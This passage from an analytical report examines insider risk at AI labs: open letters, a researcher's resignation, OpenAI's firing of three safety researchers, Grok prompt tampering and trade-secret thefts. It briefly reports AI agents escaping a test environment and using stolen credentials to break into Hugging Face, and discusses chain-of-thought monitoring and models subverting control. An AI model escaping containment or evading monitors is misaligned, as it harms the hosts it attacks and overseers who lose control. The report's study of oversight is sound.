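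Mowshowitz thought the letter's wording was deliberately broad so that people could sign without accepting any particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that fears AI could destroy humanity, complained that it understated the danger. A letter that satisfied Soares would have been a better measure of safety pessimism, but far fewer people would probably have signed it. So one can't assume that all 1,224 signatories are pessimists or that the people who didn't sign are unconcerned.

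Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267, or nearly a quarter, appeared on the public list as anonymous. Their support was not strictly open dissent, because they withheld their names, but they had not misused any access either. Some may have feared their managers, though this would be an odd reason at a company that had endorsed the letter. Others may have wanted to avoid online abuse. A lab can have many staff who will support a cause without wanting the public to know.

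### Accelerationists and open-source advocates

The letter and the survey are even less informative about these two groups. Accelerationists have an obvious reason not to sign a letter about slowing down, but people who are busy or don't care might not sign either. The lack of xAI signatories could reflect accelerationist beliefs, fear of management or a campaign that never reached the company. McCoy's remark suggests that some accelerationists follow an OpenAI employee online, but not how many work at OpenAI.

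Evidence about open-source advocates tends to concern companies rather than individual employees. Willison noted that Anthropic did not sign the companies' July letter in favour of open-weight models. Amodei responded that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on such models, but warned that authoritarian governments could build more powerful ones and that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. An Anthropic employee who wanted to publish the company's weights would therefore disagree with management, while an employee with the same belief at a company that already publishes its weights would have much less to resent. Comparing the risk at these companies would require knowing how many such employees each has.

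### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The most prominent individual protest of 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who announced his resignation on X on 8 September. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that Coxon said he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and accused both of caring more about beating each other than about acting responsibly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

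Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). The company's shares began trading about ten weeks after he resigned. Giving up that much money is better evidence of his conviction than anything he could have said, and it also removed a financial reason to promote the company. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day, so he had little need to leak anything to get attention.

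Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline but described his post as setting out the broad view that AI could end humanity. That view is a judgement about the technology and how companies are behaving, so by Axios's description, his resignation was open dissent.

Several colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns. According to OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), one of them was the company's alignment lead, who works on making AI systems follow human intentions and admitted that Anthropic had no clear solution for the most powerful systems. That account is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so its details deserve some caution. These endorsements are better evidence of dissent than the July letter because the colleagues were supporting criticism of their own employer.

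Coxon had also signed the July letter. In November he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters who were demanding a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. His protest grew stronger over four months but stayed public, as we would expect if people quit and speak out instead of acting covertly. But this is only one case, and someone who had successfully acted covertly would not discuss it in interviews.

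### Why researchers have leverage

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report from October, describes a small group of elite researchers who openly challenge their executives. They can do this because very few people have the skills to build better frontier models. Competition for them in 2025 pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Some also have vesting schedules that make it less costly to leave, and loose social media policies let them argue about AI on X. Many labs began as research groups that prized openness, so public argument was normal there before the companies became rich.

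Researchers and other employees say this pressure helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers in several states. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers at Anthropic also complicated that company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

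It's hard to tell how much of this the researchers caused, since employees have reason to overstate their influence and companies have reason to understate it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company welcomed internal debate, but that its policy depended on what it saw in its technology and how fast that was advancing. Other sources told her that executives were adapting to a political backlash and had begun to see some regulation as inevitable. Whatever their actual influence, staff who believe they can change policy have less reason to act in secret.

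A made-up example illustrates why. Suppose two employees are equally convinced that a policy is dangerous, and each values changing it at 100 points. A leak has a 30% chance of changing the policy and a 40% chance of getting the leaker caught. The first employee is a sought-after researcher who would lose 100 points in pay and influence if caught, and who has a 20% chance of changing the policy by objecting openly. The second is easier to replace, would lose 50 points if caught, and has a 1% chance of changing the policy by objecting openly.

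| | Expected value of objecting openly | Expected value of leaking |
|---|---|---|
| Sought-after researcher | 0.20 × 100 = 20 | (0.30 × 100) − (0.40 × 100) = −10 |
| Replaceable employee | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | (0.30 × 100) − (0.40 × 50) = 10 |

Although they hold the same beliefs, the researcher does better by objecting and the replaceable employee does better by leaking. The example ignores any moral objection to breaking a promise, which would count against leaking for both. If leverage works this way, the staff who argue with executives on X may be among the less likely to leak. The greater risk would come from people who share their convictions and have good access but little influence, such as an engineer who maintains the servers or a contractor who tests models.

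Leverage also has limits for the staff who have it. A company can drop a donation to keep a researcher, but it is unlikely to stop building AI, which is what a committed safety pessimist may want. Leverage also doesn't protect everyone who breaks company rules on handling information. OpenAI dismissed three employees over alleged mishandling of sensitive information the day before Curi's report appeared.

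### Does open revolt point to hidden leakers?

One could also read the events of 2026 as a warning. For every employee who criticises a lab in public, several may agree in private, and some of them may believe that letters don't work. The anonymous signatures show that at least some staff with these concerns don't want to be identified. Colleagues who publicly supported Coxon might also hesitate to report a friend who leaked for the same reasons. If petitions and resignations keep failing to slow development, people who tried them in good faith may decide that covert action is the only option left.

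This is more plausible now that some prominent people in the AI safety movement, once among Anthropic's closest allies, see the company as a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". An employee with friends in that movement could expect some of them to approve of a leak. That employee might also feel that the company had abandoned the cause they joined for, the kind of breach Thompson and Bunderson described.

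But on this reading, everyone who worries about AI is a potential leaker. The July letter isn't evidence for that, because so many of its signatories were asking for something their employers endorsed. The support for Coxon is a better reason for concern. Even so, a security team knows only about the supporters who gave their names, and those people can expect the team to look at them if a document goes missing.

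A lab could try to decide between the two readings by comparing how often signatories and similar colleagues later leak, but leaks are rare. If one in 1,000 employees leaked for a cause each year, Anthropic's 546 signatories would produce about half a leak a year, or about one if they were twice as likely as usual to leak. Even a team that knew the usual rate exactly would need roughly 10,000 person-years of data on signatories to detect that doubling reliably. Collecting that much data would take about eight years, even if all 1,224 people on the list of 29 July were tracked.

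Investigators could get evidence sooner by checking whether the leakers they catch had first raised the same objection with a manager. If most had and were ignored, better channels for raising objections might have prevented some of the leaks. If most had never objected to anything, open dissenters and leakers are probably different people, and watching the dissenters would waste effort.

New restrictions on what staff may post would offer another test, provided the lab also tracked thefts for money. If those thefts rose or fell along with ideological leaks, a change in security or detection would be the more likely cause, because someone who wants to sell a secret has little reason to protest publicly.

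## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on AI safety. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and they replied that it had punished them for doing their jobs. If OpenAI is right, some of its most safety-minded staff may have misused their access for a cause, as one would expect if strong beliefs raise the risk of insider acts. No such act took place if the researchers are right.

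### The hack and the leak

In July, before the dispute, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two outside groups examine its internal records of the attack: METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their report came out in late August. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems.

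The second event was a leak. On 1 September, the technology news site The Information published an article about a new OpenAI model called Astra. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, Astra's design improves performance but makes the model's reasoning steps less visible to humans. This worries safety researchers because many models write out their reasoning as text, known as a chain of thought, which people can read to catch a model planning something harmful. A model is monitorable to the extent that this checking works.

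OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to find the source. In September its security team called Korbak, Wang and Balesni into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and then show it their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. By this account, the company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that Greenblatt worked at Redwood at the time and that OpenAI had found disappearing messages turned on in the chats.

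According to the Free Press Journal, the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A security team dealing with suspected espionage may respond more harshly to any unexplained disclosure, whatever the employee believes about AI.

### What each side said in public

On the day of the dismissals, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*). A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source for The Information's article and said they did not know who was. They argued that they had no reason to leak the story because it had undermined their work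 on getting AI companies to agree limits on unmonitorable designs. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

The letter ended with requests that OpenAI go ahead with embedding outside safety auditors, keep its models monitorable, and set out clearly how employees may work with external safety groups.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also agreed with the recommendations. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

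OpenAI has not published which rules the three broke or what information was involved. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face attack. It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that their work with the group was at least part of the complaint.

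On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. OpenAI had until 13 November to answer, but does not appear to have published a reply. There appear to be no reports of a lawsuit by the researchers.

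The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which overstates the evidence. None of the three has described disclosing suspected wrongdoing. They defend their contacts with outsiders as part of the job and say, as Constantin reported, that they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

### Tomek Korbak and METR

Korbak had worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI to study chain-of-thought monitorability. He helped investigate why monitorability had fallen in Astra-class models, so he probably knew a good deal about the subject of the leaked story. He was also the technical point of contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

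He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him which messages were at fault or give him anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues add that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was writing the policies for it while it was under way. They say he made every effort to follow the policies in force at the time.

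His case therefore depends on dates, because a message he sent could have broken a rule that OpenAI wrote only afterwards. Judging it would require the messages, each version of the policy, and any instructions from his managers about what METR was allowed to know.

### Jasmine Wang and the executive's email

Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning in 2025 to OpenAI, where she helped lead its work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). The letter also credits her with coining "pacing", the term the July open letter made popular.

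OpenAI said it dismissed Wang for accessing an executive's email. Wang says she had permission to use the inbox for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own. She says she clicked on a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

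If that is accurate, it was an accident and not an insider act. Her account would be easier to check than anything else in the dispute, because OpenAI's records should show when she asked IT to remove the access, how many of the executive's messages she opened and how soon she reported it. The records would support her if she opened one message and reported it promptly, but not if she returned to the inbox repeatedly. Even repeated visits would not show whether she was acting for a cause.

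### Mikita Balesni and the talks between companies

Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. At OpenAI he worked on the Hugging Face investigation and was coordinating an effort to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Negotiating that kind of commitment requires talking to people outside the company, and it is hard for a company to discuss limits on model design without revealing something about its own designs.

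He wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He called the stated reason for his dismissal a pretext and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing.

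By his own account, Balesni shared materials, so the disagreement is over whether they still contained anything sensitive and who was entitled to decide that. A researcher might delete a model's name and test scores and think the document harmless, while a security officer might think the remaining description of the model's architecture was the most valuable part. Approval from his managers for the particular documents would settle most of this in his favour, much more than general support for the project would.

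### Applying the tests

Whether anyone misused access is disputed, and OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence. Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. OpenAI has the same control over what the public learns about the dismissals. It may have good reasons to withhold details, such as employee privacy or the secrecy of the information involved, but outsiders can't treat its conclusion as established just because it investigated.

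The Signal chats are weaker evidence than they may seem. Someone passing on secrets would want messages to disappear, but plenty of people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy. It is also unsurprising that safety researchers talk to other safety researchers. As an invented example, suppose 200 employees knew about Astra's design, 20 of them regularly messaged outside safety researchers, and one of those 20 leaked it. Finding such messages on an employee's phone would raise the chance that they were the leaker from 0.5% to 5%. That would justify asking questions, but 19 of the 20 employees with such messages would be innocent.

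Disappearing messages also remove evidence that could clear an innocent person. If a company requires staff to discuss its work only in channels that keep records, discussing work in disappearing messages could break that rule even if every message was harmless. OpenAI has not said publicly whether this was one of the rules the three broke.

The researchers' commitment to safety is well documented. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny. If one of them did deliberately reveal a design they thought dangerous, safety would be the most plausible motive, and none of the published accounts mentions money. But that motive doesn't establish that the disclosure took place, because OpenAI hired them to worry about safety and they would have had the same motive if they had followed every rule.

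The researchers' argument that the leak damaged their own project makes it somewhat less likely that they were the source. Companies are more reluctant to discuss their designs with each other if they expect to read about them in the press. But the argument doesn't rule the researchers out, because publicity could also have put pressure on OpenAI to change Astra, which a safety researcher might have wanted. It also applies only to the leak to The Information, since a private conversation with Greenblatt would not have had the same drawback.

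OpenAI's culture probably contributed to whatever happened. Korbak and colleagues describe a company that encouraged staff to disagree openly and draw on the expertise of independent safety groups. That culture would make unauthorised disclosures easier, but it would also explain why staff sincerely believed they had permission. The case would have been less likely at a firm where engineers never talk to outside researchers, though any company whose staff work closely with auditors could have a similar dispute.

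### If OpenAI is right, and if the researchers are

The dismissals would best support the claim if one or more of the three thought that Astra's design was dangerous, failed to change it by arguing internally, and deliberately gave details to a sympathetic outsider. That would be an ideologically motivated leak at a lab where many people share the same concerns. It would also suggest that people who dissent openly can still go on to act covertly, and that friendly outside groups make a leak easier.

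OpenAI has not publicly accused them of that, however. "Mishandling" covers carelessness as well as deliberate disclosure. An employee who repeatedly discusses work on an unapproved app may deserve dismissal, but isn't an ideologically motivated insider if they never meant to reveal anything. Even if OpenAI is entirely right that the three violated its policies, the case might not support the claim.

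If the researchers are right, OpenAI mistook committed staff for leakers and dismissed three people for authorised work and an accident. The dismissals could also make real leaks more likely. The letter describes former colleagues as afraid to speak, and Wang warned that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Staff who believe this may keep quiet, but some may decide that leaking anonymously is safer than speaking openly.

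Both sides could also be partly right. The letter says Balesni acted within the company's "norms as they stood at the time", which isn't quite the same as following its written rules. Staff and managers may have routinely shared more than the rules allowed until the Astra article prompted OpenAI to enforce them. The answer could also differ among the three cases, which involved an email inbox, a set of redacted documents and an evaluator's questions. The motive and the alleged misuse both remain unresolved.

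### The dismissals of 2024

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner disputed the allegation, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three external researchers, according to the Free Press Journal. Much less is public about Izmailov's case, so his motive is unknown.

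Aschenbrenner also said OpenAI told him he was being fired rather than warned because he had written a memo about the company's security. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz thought this looked like retaliation against a whistleblower if Aschenbrenner's account was true, and said he had seen no denial from OpenAI. The lack of a denial is only weak support for that account, since companies often avoid discussing former employees.

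Aschenbrenner and Balesni both acknowledged sharing something and denied that it was sensitive. But Balesni's job involved regular contact with outside organisations, so he has a stronger argument that he was authorised. The similarity is also hard to interpret because both disputes happened at OpenAI. They could reflect the convictions of its safety staff, or managers who are unusually strict about disclosure or unusually vague about the rules.

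### When talking to outsiders is the job

Outside evaluators used to need much less from a lab's employees, because they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can already do harm while the company is using it internally. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs, which tests of the finished model cannot reveal.

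An evaluator examining those risks has to ask about training methods, internal tools and past failures, which are among the things a lab most wants to keep secret. Whoever answers is disclosing confidential information every day, with permission. Whether a particular statement is a duty or a leak can depend on whether it falls within the agreed scope.

Suppose an evaluator asks an employee why a monitor failed to detect an agent stealing a password. The true explanation may be that the agent's reasoning was hard to read, and the evaluator will then ask why. A full answer could reveal an unreleased design and may break a confidentiality rule, but a partial answer may mislead the evaluator about the incident. Strong beliefs could affect what the employee says even if nobody plans a leak. In doubtful cases, an employee who fears catastrophe may be more willing to tell the evaluator more, while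 one who cares mostly about the company's reputation may say less.

Personal ties make it harder to tell which conversations are authorised. Balesni had helped to found an organisation that evaluates OpenAI's models, and Redwood had permission to study the Hugging Face records while one of its researchers was in contact with OpenAI staff on Signal. A conversation between friends could easily move from the attack, which Redwood had permission to examine, to Astra's design, which it may not have had permission to discuss. Clear rules would protect both the company's secrets and any employee who later had to show that a conversation was authorised.

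### The embedded assessors

OpenAI created a more formal channel in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements set rules on the scope of each assessment, discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

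The first projects are fairly small. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to align or control them. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project at OpenAI's offices to check how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

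Employees can now tell more easily which contact is authorised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo can talk freely only to employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the assessors, the company must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. Under a rule like this, someone in Korbak's position would know in advance whether he could speak to Apollo, although he would still have to judge how much to reveal. An employee who used a private chat would find it harder to claim afterwards that nobody had explained the rules.

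The same restriction makes this a poor channel for whistleblowers. An employee who thinks management is hiding a dangerous result can't quietly tell an assessor if the assessor must first notify management. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that they have a process for getting statements from the company about things they learn informally. Those provisions help the assessors, but they don't give the employee confidentiality.

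Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

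The agreements also bear on the researchers' suspicions about why they lost their jobs. They had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to sharply limit outside auditors' access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which counts somewhat against the first fear. The narrow access fits the second, but a company worried about leaks would have had reason to restrict access even without the dismissals.

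Much of the contact behind the October dispute still falls outside these agreements. They cover assessments of OpenAI, so they don't set out what someone in Balesni's role could reveal while negotiating with other AI companies. Redwood Research is not one of the four assessors, so an employee who messaged one of its researchers about a model's design still could not rely on the new rules as permission.

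## Political prompt changes at xAI, and thefts and sabotage at other AI developers

In February and May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the political instructions given to its chatbot Grok. xAI admitted both changes and blamed people acting without permission. There is less doubt that someone misused their access here than in the case of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, but far more doubt about who did it and why.

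### How someone changed Grok's answers

A system prompt is a set of high-level instructions that guides a chatbot's behaviour (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*). The developer's software inserts this text before each conversation, usually where the user can't see it. Changing it doesn't require retraining the model or editing its weights. An employee with the right permissions can alter the answers every user gets by adding one sentence, and a colleague can reverse the change by deleting it.

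In February, users noticed that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, replied on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone because they thought it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the instruction but did not name the employee, who doesn't appear to have given a public account.

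The second change became visible on 14 May, when Grok's account on X began replying to dozens of posts with information about "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that white South Africans are victims of a campaign of extermination. Many of the posts had nothing to do with South Africa. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide* reports that, according to xAI, someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the company also said the change had circumvented its existing review process for prompts.

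This time xAI didn't describe the person. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company had not said what happened to the personnel involved. They could have been junior engineers or senior managers. Some people suspected Musk, who was born in South Africa and had made similar claims, but nobody has published evidence that he ordered the change. If he or another executive with the authority to approve the change ordered it, it was company policy rather than an insider act, and xAI's explanation was misleading.

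It is hard to tell from Grok's replies what the person intended. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. The person may have wanted a particular answer only when users asked about South Africa, but Grok also gave it in unrelated conversations. Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll that month, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change caused this.

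### The review controls

After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also published Grok's system prompts on GitHub and said it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

A lab can use controls like these without knowing what its staff believe. As an invented example, suppose 200 employees can each edit a prompt alone, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of making a rogue change in a given year. The lab has about a 10% chance of at least one rogue change that year. If strong political beliefs doubled each person's chance, the lab's risk would rise to about 18%. But if a second person had to approve every edit and missed only one rogue change in 20, the risk of one getting through would be about 1%, even with the doubled figure. This assumes that the approver acts independently, but two employees with the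 same cause could approve each other's edits. Someone could also bypass the review, as happened in May.

Review also can't prevent a change the company wants. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company removed that directive on 8 July and didn't say an employee had added it without permission. Hall thought xAI's changes had made the chatbot more likely to reproduce toxic content. So when a chatbot suddenly produces extreme political content, that is not, by itself, evidence of a rogue insider.

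### Were the Grok changes ideological?

If Babuschkin was right, the February employee deliberately changed a live product without approval. This was an insider act if the employee knew the change needed approval, but closer to a mistake if they were a new recruit who had misunderstood how xAI worked.

The motive is unclear. The employee may have supported Musk and Trump politically, wanted to spare the company's owner embarrassment, or been trying to fix a chatbot that kept giving the same answer to questions about misinformation. Babuschkin's claim that the employee thought the change would help is consistent with all three. Protecting the owner would resemble the behaviour that Umphress and colleagues studied, in which staff act unethically to benefit their employer. An employee could do that simply to please the boss, without any ideological motive.

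Babuschkin's remark about OpenAI also deserves some caution, because he had an obvious reason to blame a newcomer's background instead of xAI's own culture. A recruit who had quickly absorbed that culture and concluded that protecting Musk's reputation was part of the job might have made the same change.

The May change looks more political because it concerned a specific claim about race in South Africa. Someone who believed the claim might have wanted Grok to spread it. But the result embarrassed xAI, so someone who disliked Musk could also have inserted a crude version of his views to make him look ridiculous. Or an employee could have been following an informal order. Politics is a plausible motive for both changes, but xAI hasn't released evidence that would establish it for either.

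Neither change matches the aims of any of the four groups of believers. An effective altruist would gain nothing from hiding criticism of Trump, and making Grok talk about South Africa wouldn't help an accelerationist speed up AI. An open-source advocate might welcome the publication of the prompts, but that was the company's response to the South Africa change. A safety pessimist might conceivably want to show how easily a lab can lose control of its chatbot, but there is no sign that anyone at xAI had this motive.

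So even if politics motivated both changes, they don't support the claim that strong views *about AI* produce insiders. A political partisan at a newspaper or a search engine could have had similar reasons to act. The changes do give some support to the harm version of the claim, since one sentence in the prompt can affect every conversation with a popular chatbot. Users noticed both changes and xAI reversed them, but a subtler instruction that affected only a few relevant answers might have lasted much longer.

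### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

The courts have examined motive much more closely in the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. He began taking trade secrets three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the pages covered the design of Google's custom AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, and a custom network card for moving data quickly between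 machines. These plans for the equipment that trains large models could help a competitor build many models of its own.

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 and expanded the charges in February 2025 to seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Only for the espionage counts did prosecutors have to prove that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026, but Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August for lack of evidence and left the theft convictions in place.

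On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports a $25,000 fine instead. Each theft count carried a maximum sentence of ten years.

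The evidence that Ding had a business motive is strong. Around June 2022, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of the first Chinese company. By early 2023 he was founding his own company, Zhisuan, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In June 2026, Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of theft or grant a new trial, and wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

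Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai is weak evidence of patriotism. He wrote in late 2023 that he would "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" of an international standard, but applicants for government support have good reason to write what the government wants to read. He also applied months after the uploads had ended, so we can infer little from the application about why he began. By then, according to Chhabria in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

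Ding's lawyers told the jury that prosecutors had no evidence he intended to use any of the technical documents for his start-up or for the Chinese government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). That argument failed, but it wouldn't have supported the claim about ideology even if it had succeeded, because the lawyers didn't suggest that he had acted for an ideological cause instead.

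Shared beliefs within Google's culture don't seem to have contributed to the theft either. The original indictment alleged that another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China, which made him appear to be at work. A colleague might do that as a favour without knowing about the theft or sharing a cause with Ding. Ding had access to valuable files and had investors to impress, and engineers at chip companies and carmakers can be in the same position.

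Ding is appealing his conviction. In October, the US State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions cover five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). They show that the US government still treats the theft as a matter of competition with China, but they add no evidence about Ding's own motives.

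### Xuechen Li and the move to OpenAI

xAI has accused one of its own early engineers of a similar theft. Xuechen Li joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 engineers, helped to train Grok, and had access to components across the company's whole technology stack. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges the following sequence in the summer of 2025:

- 23 July: Li receives more than $4.7 million from a sale of xAI shares.
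- 25 July: Li receives another $2.2 million and, on the same day, copies confidential files from a work laptop to a personal storage system.
- 28 July: Li resigns, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.
- 1 August: Li signs a certificate that is meant to confirm the return of all xAI documents.
- 19 August: Li is due to start at OpenAI.

The company also alleges that Li deleted browser history and system logs, and renamed and compressed files before uploading them. It says that Li, with a lawyer present, admitted in a handwritten document to stealing the files and trying to hide the theft. If that is accurate, Li moved the files to personal storage deliberately. But this is xAI's description of the admission, and xAI has an interest in winning the lawsuit.

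Li's most plausible motive is career advancement, because the files could have been useful in a new job at a competitor. Li got the $7 million by selling shares with xAI's help, not by selling secrets, so it is weaker evidence of a financial motive than it looks. The payments may explain why Li waited until late July to leave, but not why someone who had just become rich would risk a lawsuit for a copy of the code. People also keep their old work out of habit or pride. Nothing in xAI's allegations suggests that Li wanted to publish the code, slow down AI or expose wrongdoing.

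A judge issued a temporary restraining order against Li on 2 September 2025. Li's lawyer had conceded that an order would come, but worried that parts of it could force Li to provide evidence for a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). There appear to be no public reports of criminal charges or of a final judgment in xAI's lawsuit, so the theft remains an allegation.

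xAI then sued OpenAI too. It accused its rival of hiring at least eight of its employees to get at its secrets, and of using large pay packages to entice Li and a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, to steal code, as described in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit, and dismissed an amended version in June 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, she thought xAI was presenting routine parts of hiring, such as asking candidates about past projects, as attempts to induce theft. Her ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct, so it doesn't clear Li or Fraiture. It does weaken the idea that OpenAI paid them to take the code.

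This case is a useful comparison with the Grok changes because both happened at the same company within months of each other. An engineer with very broad access can threaten a lab whether or not the lab's staff feel strongly about politics or AI.

### The ByteDance intern

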